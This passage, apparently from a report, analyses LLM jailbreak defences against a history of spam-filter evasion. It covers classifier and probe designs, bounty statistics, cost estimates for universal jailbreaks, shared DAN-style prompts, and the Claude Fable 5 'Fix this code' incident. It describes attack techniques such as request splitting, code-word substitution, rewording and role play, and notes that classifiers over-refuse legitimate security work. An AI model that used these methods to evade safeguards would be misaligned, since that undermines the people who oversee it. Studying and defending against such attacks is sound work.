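One classifier checks the user's request. It also learned to block attempts to agree on a code for the answer. The other classifier scores the answer after every token, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues found that training worked better when they used the highest score so far:

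$$P_t = \max_{s \le t} \, p_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the estimated chance, after $s$ tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. Harmless text added after a harmful passage would lower a spam filter's total, but it cannot lower a maximum. Harmless text placed before the passage might still help an attacker, because the classifier's estimate at each token also depends on the tokens before it.

### Thousands of hours against a prototype

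Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic counted 183 active participants over two months. Participants were offered up to $15,000 to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task. Because the plausible range was 3,242 to 7,417 hours, they reported the total as "over 3,000".

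Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required a similar level of detail, the best participant got six. One attack seemed to succeed because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone in a laboratory would not have revealed this error.

The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. A filter that blocks a lot is easier to make secure, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons. This version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

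The best result in human testing therefore came from the prototype, and the low refusal rate came from the practical version, which was tested against an automated set of attacks. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues reported on tests of a two-classifier system around the same model, tuned to refuse 0.1% of a sample of chats. By then, red-teamers had found four attacks that got answers to every target question. The red-teamers estimated that they had needed 27 hours each on average.

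### Reading the answer with its question

Two kinds of attack had worked on the older system. One split a harmful request into fragments and scattered them through a longer, harmless text, so the classifier that checked requests missed it. The other had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, which the classifier that checked answers could not interpret because it was not given the request.

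The redesign of January 2026 uses an "exchange classifier", which assesses the answer in the context of the request while the model writes it. A code word is easier to recognise next to the text that explains it, and the fragments of a split request tend to recombine in the answer.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to the larger one. It can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing anyone, because it only decides which exchanges the larger one checks.

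For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds up weighted measurements of the model's internal activity as it writes. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

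The probe adds up weights, as a naive Bayes spam filter does, but the model's activity at each token depends on all the text before it. In training, the developers average the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. This short window gives an attacker much less room to dilute the score with padding than an average over the whole prompt would.

If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

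$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers made more similar mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic for a closer look, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe had sent on. The full system used about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier.

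### What a 0.05% flag rate means

The final system flagged 500 of every million exchanges (0.05%). The practical version of 2025 added 3,800 refusals per million, which makes the improvement look almost eightfold. The reduction was about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own build of the older design, which refused 730 per million (0.073%) in production. The two intermediate versions refused even fewer than the final system, at 380 and 360 per million.

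The flag rate is also different from the false-positive rate, because some flagged exchanges really are harmful. If a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the system catches a share $r$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the flag rate is

$$F = \pi r + (1 - \pi) f$$

Anthropic published $F$ but not the other quantities. Even if a system catches every harmful exchange, at most $\pi / F$ of its flags can be correct. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, at most 10 of the 500 flags per million exchanges are correct. If one in 10,000 is harmful, at most 100 are correct. In both cases, a company that banned every flagged user would ban mostly innocent people.

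For most users this is a small nuisance. If flags were spread evenly across users, someone who sends 20 requests a day would be flagged about once every 100 days at a 0.05% rate, and about once every 13 days at a 0.38% rate. But flags are not spread evenly, and chemists and biologists probably trigger them much more often than other people because these filters look for dangerous science. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

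The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own network, until Anthropic had better ways to limit access to known users. Anthropic acknowledged that such testing is part of a security professional's daily work and that it differs from crime in who does it and with whose permission, but a classifier cannot determine either from the request.

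### Thirteen, two, five and one

Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The rates in the table are the counts divided by the number of queries red-teamers sent.

| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
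| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier appears to have halved the rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but its estimated rate rests on only two discoveries. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a steady rate, the 95% interval is 1.1 to 32 per million queries for the new design (two in 226,000) and 10 to 32 per million for the old one (13 in 695,000). The new design could therefore be ten times better than the old one or no better.

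If the two designs were equally strong and each of the 15 vulnerabilities was equally likely to turn up on any query, the smaller test would have had two or fewer about 25% of the time. The three redesigned versions together give stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If nothing had improved, a result that good would occur only about 4% of the time. The redesign probably helped, but how much is unclear from these data.

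Even this calculation is generous, because queries are not independent. One person may send thousands while refining a single idea. Anthropic also changed the target model, the prizes and half of the questions between trials. The rate also depends on how attackers work. A system looks safer when a program finds a weakness in 200,000 queries than when a person finds the same weakness in 50. For comparison, Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed a few thousand test messages.

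Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one who found its only serious vulnerability reported spending 30 hours. These figures also need careful interpretation, because the smaller one excludes the time spent by participants who failed, and an attacker cannot know in advance who will succeed.

No bounty participant found an attack that got the two-stage version to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, a footnote in the paper reports that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore depended partly on who took part. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak for the final system, but they do not say whether the same experts attacked it.

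In February 2026, a month after the redesign, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it described as an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic found that the attack reduced Claude models' accuracy only slightly.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, often before release and with the developers' help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) mainly measures how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For questions about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to find one for one model, using an attack that was already public. For another model, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and a new attack. The new attack got answers to 89% of requests, compared with 98% for the old one.

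The institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Its other timings show how uneven the progress was.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Same model, different subjects | 10 minutes (other misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Open and closed models | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

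Users of an open model can simply switch off a separate guard classifier and strip out much of the refusal training.

More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public contest, a model's score on graduate-level science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute concluded that the developer's effort mattered most. This fits the finding that the same model was far better protected in the one subject where its developer had worked hardest.

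Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls time to a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He says that the attackers have built more sophisticated methods every time the defenders made progress. If the team got faster between two tests, the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours understates the improvement in the safeguards. However, each figure comes from one team's work on one model and depends partly on when somebody happens to have the right idea. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

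The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a team at a British institute got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

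### A price for each model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tried to make the comparison fairer by attacking several companies' models in the same way and calculating the cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, including role play, fake documents, encodings and follow-up questions. Companies patch public jailbreaks, so verbatim copies seldom keep working. The researchers therefore rebuilt the ideas in new forms and wrote software to combine them.

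More than 100 million combinations were possible. In July 2026, testers tried 1,000 chosen at random and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. Each combination had to pass two short tests before it was tried on all 72 harmful requests in a subject. It counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

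| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. A skilled attacker would therefore probably pay much less than $58 or $278. The success counts may also be too low, because in a sample the automated judges missed 24% of the successes that people recognised and wrongly counted only 2% of the failures as successes.

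Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tries one combination at a time and stops at the first reliable one. In outline, the cost is

$$\text{price per query} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{queries per combination}$$

with a surcharge if the working jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, because the model then has fewer separate weaknesses to stumble on. The attacker needs about 103 queries to be confident that a combination really works 75% of the time. A thrifty attacker tries each one on eight requests first and drops it if fewer than half succeed. For chemical weapons questions on Grok 4.5, this attacker pays about $102. One who runs the full test on every combination pays $719. Such choices move the prices a good deal, but they did not change the order of the models.

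The $14,000 figure is a different kind of number, because it comes from finding nothing. If a share $p$ of all combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is

$$(1 - p)^{1000}$$

This drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. The researchers can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work, and they derive the minimum price from that limit. That minimum applies only to someone who draws at random from this collection. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Those attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models.

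FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any subject, yet the UK institute had found one for cyber misuse in six hours of expert work, which would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour. The comparison is not exact, since OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI ran its tests, and the $3,000 leaves out the years the institute's team had spent building its methods. Still, a cost estimate based on one search method clearly does not set a minimum for an attacker who uses another.

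None of the 1,000 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for biological questions on any of the four models, including the two that were cheap to break on other topics. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5.

### Results from autumn 2026

Newer models have kept improving on their developers' own tests. Only 8.5% of OpenAI's disguised cyber requests got past GPT-6 Astra's refusals. OpenAI also replays jailbreaks from earlier tests to check that old weaknesses have not returned, and runs new automated attacks. It makes the model refuse more often for accounts it considers risky.

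A low failure rate gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If ten different disguises each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real disguises are not independent, and OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring behind the refusals, so 59% is not an estimate of how often attacks on Astra succeed. But the calculation shows why a failure rate and a time to first success can give such different impressions of the same model.

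Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, published a comparison by the company Scale AI in November. The leading open model gave a forbidden answer to 44% of 1,849 prompts asking for cyber misuse. Every leading closed model did so for under 16% of the prompts, and the two best for under 1%. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so a model cannot do well in their scheme by refusing everything.

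What counts as a break is still in dispute. Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Some of those outputs might have been successes under a test that counts any answer to a forbidden question, but not under the bounty's standard of detailed answers to most of the questions.

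### When one success is enough

A spam filter works if disguising a message costs the spammer more than its delivery is worth, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model. The harm from spam depends on its volume, so a filter that stops 99% of it removes about 99% of the nuisance and may make spamming unprofitable for many spammers.

Instructions for a weapon are different, because one complete set in the wrong hands may be enough. They can also be worth far more to the attacker. A criminal group or a government that would spend millions on an attack will not give up over $14,000, let alone $58. Higher prices do more to deter people with little money, skill or patience. That helps, because such people are surely more numerous, but they are not necessarily the most dangerous attackers.

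Attackers can also share the cost of finding an attack. Lowd and Meek's spammer could spread the work of finding good words over millions of messages, and many people can reuse a universal jailbreak. If 1,000 people use one that cost $14,000 to find, the cost is $14 per person. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that nobody can patch a model after people have downloaded it, so a shared jailbreak keeps working indefinitely. The owner of a closed model can usually fix a weakness once it learns of it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find.

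The attacker's freedom to choose a target is another difference from spam. A spammer who wants to reach Hotmail's users has to get past Hotmail's filter. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can ask any model that knows the answer, so the price that matters is the lowest one:

$$C = \min_i C_i$$

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its results, makes this argument. By its July figures, if the price of breaking Claude Fable 5 had risen from $14,000 to $1 million, the cheapest model to break would still have cost $58. But the minimum should be calculated separately for each subject and include only models good enough for the task. In biology, all four models withstood the random search, so better safeguards on any one of them would not have been wasted in the same way.

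Real attackers face some obstacles that are missing from all of these trials. Red-teamers have permission, so they can carry on after thousands of refusals, while a company may close a criminal's account. If a company noticed one in every 1,000 hostile queries and closed the account, an account would last about 1,000 queries on average. The rate found for Anthropic's final system was roughly one serious vulnerability per 200,000 queries, so an attacker would go through about 200 accounts to find one. Buying that many accounts may not be hard, but the attacker would have to do it unnoticed, which a bounty hunter does not.

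The UK institute defends safeguards because they give people time to prepare. Developers keep finding cheaper ways to build a model with any given ability, so a dangerous ability will eventually be available in a model with weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the best models delay that moment and give everyone else an "adaptation buffer". The institute put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months in late 2025. That may be long enough to repair many of the software flaws a new model can find, but it is a short time to prepare for a new biological threat.

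## Observations of filters in use

Red-teamers are invited to attack, and researchers choose the attacks they test, so people have to study the mail, web pages and prompts that filters process in ordinary use to learn what other attackers do. These records show which tricks attackers bothered to use and how long they kept using them, but seldom how many attempts got through.

### The argument over Bayesian filters

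In the early 2000s, makers of spam filters disagreed about whether spammers could get past Bayesian filters (naive Bayes filters and their relatives) by adding words to their messages. John Graham-Cumming reviewed the dispute for Virus Bulletin in 2006 and noticed that each company's opinion matched the kind of filter it sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said the trick worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said the trick had little if any success. Graham-Cumming also had a stake, as a member of the project behind POPFile, a free Bayesian filter.

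Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay had made Bayesian filters popular, made the best argument in their defense. He pointed out that neutral words would not outweigh a sales pitch. Spammers would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, which they could not know. This argument is convincing for a filter that one person trains on one mailbox, but much weaker for a filter that many people share. About a hundred well-chosen words were enough to get spam past the filter that Lowd and Meek trained on Hotmail users' mail.

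Graham-Cumming's 2004 tests of POPFile were consistent with Graham's argument. When he padded a short spam message with random words, the filter delivered 0.04% of the versions. An attack with feedback worked, but it required sending 10,000 messages to a single user. The feedback came from a web bug in each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone has opened the message, so the user could stop the attack by switching off remote images.

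The review also reported a criticism of Wittel and Wu, who had got padded spam past SpamBayes. Their test messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily, so real spam might have been caught more often.

Graham-Cumming concluded that the attacks were real but either impractical or easy to defeat. In one of his examples, a poisoning attack on his own test filter, he had to send 341,700 junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 junk messages for each spam message delivered.

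The review relied on experiments, however, and nobody in the debate published records of how much padded spam reached real inboxes. Process Software did observe that spammers still used the tricks very often, which could mean that padding worked on some filters, or only that it took almost no effort to add.

In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) described a low-effort attack on the spam filter POPFile that needed no feedback and no knowledge of the recipient. POPFile counted every repetition of a word separately, so a single word only weakly associated with legitimate mail could outweigh the rest of the message if it appeared often enough. Using mail from several long-time users, they estimated that the attack would work 50% to 80% of the time, whereas users normally reported that the filter missed less than 1% of spam.

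POPFile was vulnerable because it counted repeats of a word within a message, whereas SpamBayes counted each word once. POPFile's developers could fix the problem by capping the count. Guillion and Graham-Cumming did not report any spammer using the attack. But the episode shows that the verdict of "impractical or defeatable" gave little assurance about other attacks, since it covered only those published by then.

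### Tricks that died out and tricks that lasted

In 2006 Calton Pu and Steve Webb traced how often spammers used particular tricks over several years. They ran archived spam through SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of hand-written rules, many of which detect one trick each. Every rule that matches adds to a message's score, and the filter usually blocks the message if the total passes 5. Pu and Webb described two patterns: "extinction", in which spammers abandon a trick after some time, and "co-existence", in which they keep using it although filters detect it.

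Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues extended this work in 2010 in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran 2,223,353 spam messages, collected between 1998 and 2010, through six releases of SpamAssassin dating from 2002 to 2009. The release in which a rule first appears shows roughly when the filter's developers responded to a spamming trick, so the researchers could compare how common the trick was before and after.

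Most tricks became rarer once a filter release detected them. For example, spammers used HTML, the formatting code in e-mail, to hide suspicious words from the filter while the recipient still saw them. They took up this trick widely in 2003 and then slowly gave it up. Pu and Webb credited the filters, and Calais Guerra and colleagues agreed, citing the rules SpamAssassin added against the trick in 2004. But the decline began at the end of 2003, about six months before that release, so something else must have started it, perhaps other filters.

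Spammers' use of illegal characters in the subject line dipped after SpamAssassin began to detect them in 2003, then rose above its earlier level and did not fall again until after 2008. A rule adds to a message's score without necessarily blocking the message, so a spammer can keep using a detected trick if the rest of the message scores low enough.

The timing of the releases shows how quickly spammers changed their messages. For each message, Calais Guerra and colleagues identified the release with the most matching rules. This was the January 2007 release for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, which its developers had been able to study, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. These figures do not measure how much spam the release missed, because a message can match fewer rules and still score above 5.

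Old tricks also survived. In 2010 the filter's newest release was the best match for 60% of spam, and older releases were better for the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggested that some spammers used outdated mailing software or still believed in old methods. Spam of the kind common in 2006 also increased again in 2010, and they thought spammers might have noticed that the newest release detected it less well. The developers had removed 253 rules from that release and added only 92. A filter that replaces old rules with new ones can therefore become vulnerable to old tricks again. OpenAI replays old jailbreaks against new models to guard against the same problem.

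Other evidence suggests that spam changed less than the term "arms race" implies. Calais Guerra and colleagues cite Sullivan's study of 2,500 spam messages, in which features that stayed constant over time explained 70% of the variation between messages and changing features explained 16%. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 messages and added formal definitions, including one for "complex" trends that are neither extinction nor co-existence.

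A trick can also disappear because spammers have found a way to bypass the filter entirely. In *The game goes on*, Thomas and Samosseiko of the security company Sophos reported that spammers were putting their entire message into a randomly altered image. A filter that scores words has no text to work on, but the recipient can read the advertisement without decoding it.

### Evasion without gradients

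Many published attacks rely on gradients, which measure how much the filter's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This lets the attacker directly pick the changes that affect the score most. Zou and colleagues used gradients to find their suffixes. Computing a gradient requires access to the inner workings of the model or of a similar one.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues questioned whether criminals compute gradients. The team, which included academics and people from industry, examined three real cases with the help of large companies. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify any attacker who does so.

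One of the three cases concerned phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023) that some security companies now detect these pages by checking whether they look like a well-known brand's site. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Apruzzese and colleagues found more than 9,000 phishing sites that had evaded a commercial detector. The attackers had relied on their practical knowledge of phishing. For example, if a page has no logo, a detector that compares logos has nothing to compare.

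An evasive phishing page has to resemble the real site closely enough to fool visitors, but not so closely that the detector flags it, and changes that help with one goal may hurt the other. Draganovic and colleagues therefore studied how people respond to evasive pages. A page that gets past the filter but convinces no one is useless to the attacker, as is a garbled answer from a jailbroken chatbot.

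More recent work on network intrusion detectors makes the same point about gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that intruders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and that these detectors are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. The most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. The paper cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases and does not add a new search.

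The laboratory attacks are still relevant. Gradients mainly reduce the number of trials an attacker needs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could instead make random changes to a file, see how the detector responds and keep the best version. Investigators might also fail to recognise a gradient attack, because a finished phishing page or malicious file carries no record of how it was made.

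Attackers need some way of seeing results. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviewed case studies from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems by both criminals and red teams. The attacker typically begins by finding a way to query the model without limit and observe its responses. Lowd and Meek had modelled this advantage in their active attacks on spam filters.

### Jailbreaks passed around online

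The early chatbot jailbreaks were also handmade. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for over 100 days, and the busiest refined and shared 36 over 250 days.

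Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups of similarly worded prompts. Most groups had fewer than nine prompts. These circulated for 42 days on average, usually between two accounts, while the larger groups lasted 208 days and passed through 24 accounts. One highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days.

A prompt can stay online after it has stopped working, so the researchers also tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups. They asked three successive versions of GPT-3.5 a set of 390 forbidden questions, five times with each prompt. The table gives the share that the model answered.

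| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Best of the 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The averages understate how much the jailbreaks helped with the more dangerous questions, because many of the "forbidden" questions asked for legal opinions, campaign material and the like, which the model often provided anyway. The March version answered 5% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52% with one. For political lobbying, the jailbreaks reduced the share from 97% to 90%, because some of the role-play instructions led the model to decline.

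The jailbreak prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but their success rate fell sharply in November. The November version answered as many questions as before when they were asked without a jailbreak prompt, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the questions themselves. It had apparently changed the system to recognise the jailbreak prompts, because the November version also refused harmless questions, such as simple sums, when Shen and colleagues put them inside the blocked prompts.

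A defence of this kind is easy to get round by rewording the prompt. Rewording raised the success rate of the best prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and it usually took fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original. Some less popular prompts had never stopped working, including three from outside the 11 largest groups that still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November.

The oldest group, built around the original "Do Anything Now" prompt, last appeared in October 2023, 276 days after it was first seen. Shen and colleagues suspect that repeated patching by developers ended it. The November version came out a few weeks later, so it cannot have been the cause. People may have moved on to newer prompts, just as spammers began to abandon hidden HTML before SpamAssassin had rules against it.

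Prompts also grew longer over the year, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updates. People seem to have added text to overcome each new safeguard. But Shen and colleagues found only a weak relation between length and success, which could easily have been due to chance, so much of the extra text may have been useless. Spammers also kept adding random words after the words had begun to make their messages easier to catch.

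### An old jailbreak on a new model

A shared jailbreak works only until the developer blocks it. In early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and all 50 had worked.

More than a year later, FAR.AI tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, in its *Security Stress Test* of May 2026. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made openly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier V3.2. This jailbreak, which supposedly puts the model into an unrestricted test mode, worked on every request without any change and took the testers about 15 minutes. Two methods that they developed themselves took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology,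 chemistry and coding.

V4-Pro would have received a perfect score on a test that used only plain requests. It had evidently learned to refuse harmful requests, but its training had not covered a disguise that anyone could look up. By contrast, the well-known role-play prompts that Luo and Han tried on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never worked.

Nobody can patch downloaded copies of an open model like V4-Pro. But the testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have put a guard classifier in front of the model and updated it at any time. The carry-over therefore reflects what DeepSeek did as well as the limits of open models. The problem was milder for SpamAssassin's users, because an old release kept its gaps but they could install a newer one.

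### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to act against a model within days of its release. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards. It had also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. After the government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

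Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood the method to be essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic objected that if regulators withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything, but it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a clear legal process.

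Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the technique came down to three words, "Fix this code". Katie Moussouris, a security executive who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, gives the fullest outside account in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown her the research paper. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, in several steps and partly by hand.

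Moussouris does not consider this a jailbreak, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day. CyberScoop reported that other experts also doubted that the research had unlocked the dangerous abilities officials feared. It was still a jailbreak, regardless of how much harm it made possible, because rewording the request obtained help that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to withhold.

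Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that was not available elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but Moussouris, who had read the paper, also thought the capability was common.

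Anthropic said it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, the Amazon technique got into this margin but no further. Spam filters also have a threshold, but setting it low serves a new purpose here, because an attacker who gets slightly past it has not yet reached anything valuable.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, and in July complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

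### What "over 99%" measures

A block rate for one technique is a narrow measurement. Suppose a share $s$ of all attacks use the technique, the filter blocks a share $b$ of those, and it blocks a share $c$ of all other attacks. Its overall block rate is

$$B = s\,b + (1 - s)\,c$$

If the technique makes up 5% of attacks ($s$) and the filter blocks 90% of the others ($c$), raising the block rate for the technique ($b$) from 0 to 99% raises the overall rate from 85.5% to about 90.5%. If attackers then stop using the technique, $s$ falls to zero and the overall rate is 90%, whatever $b$ is. Anthropic published $b$ for the Amazon technique, but that figure does not measure $c$.

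The figure shows that a company can close a known gap quickly. Anthropic trained and released the new classifier within 19 days of the order, whereas the main SpamAssassin releases that Calais Guerra and colleagues studied came nine months to more than two years apart. The figure also rules out the kind of neglect that FAR.AI found at DeepSeek.

How far the fix extends depends on what the classifier learned to recognise. OpenAI's safeguard of November 2023 apparently recognised the wording of known prompts, so it blocked harmless sums and missed reworded attacks. Anthropic says its classifier targets the behaviour described in the Amazon report. A filter that recognises behaviour should hold up better when an attacker changes the words. But the behaviour here is repairing code, which honest programmers do constantly, so the filter inevitably inconveniences them. This trade-off is rare in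 spam filtering because few personal emails resemble advertisements for pills.

Two other results, neither of which follows from the 99% figure, also favoured Fable 5. Researchers from the US Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model. Anthropic wrote, however, that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

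### Who reports a miss

When a spam filter misses a message, the recipient is annoyed and can report it with a click. The report gives the provider a new labelled example of the kind of spam its filter misses. Lowd and Meek's filters were also trained on users' labels.

When a chatbot's safeguards miss a harmful request, usually only the person who made it sees the answer, and that person has good reason not to report it. The company can search its own records, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. But nobody has labelled the successful attacks in those records, and a classifier that missed an attack the first time may miss it again.

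Developers therefore depend more on outside researchers, who often have no way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks on chemical, biological and nuclear topics, researchers had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign an agreement that could bar them from ever discussing their findings, even with another company whose model had the same weakness. The companies also judged the severity of each report themselves, by rules that researchers could not see.

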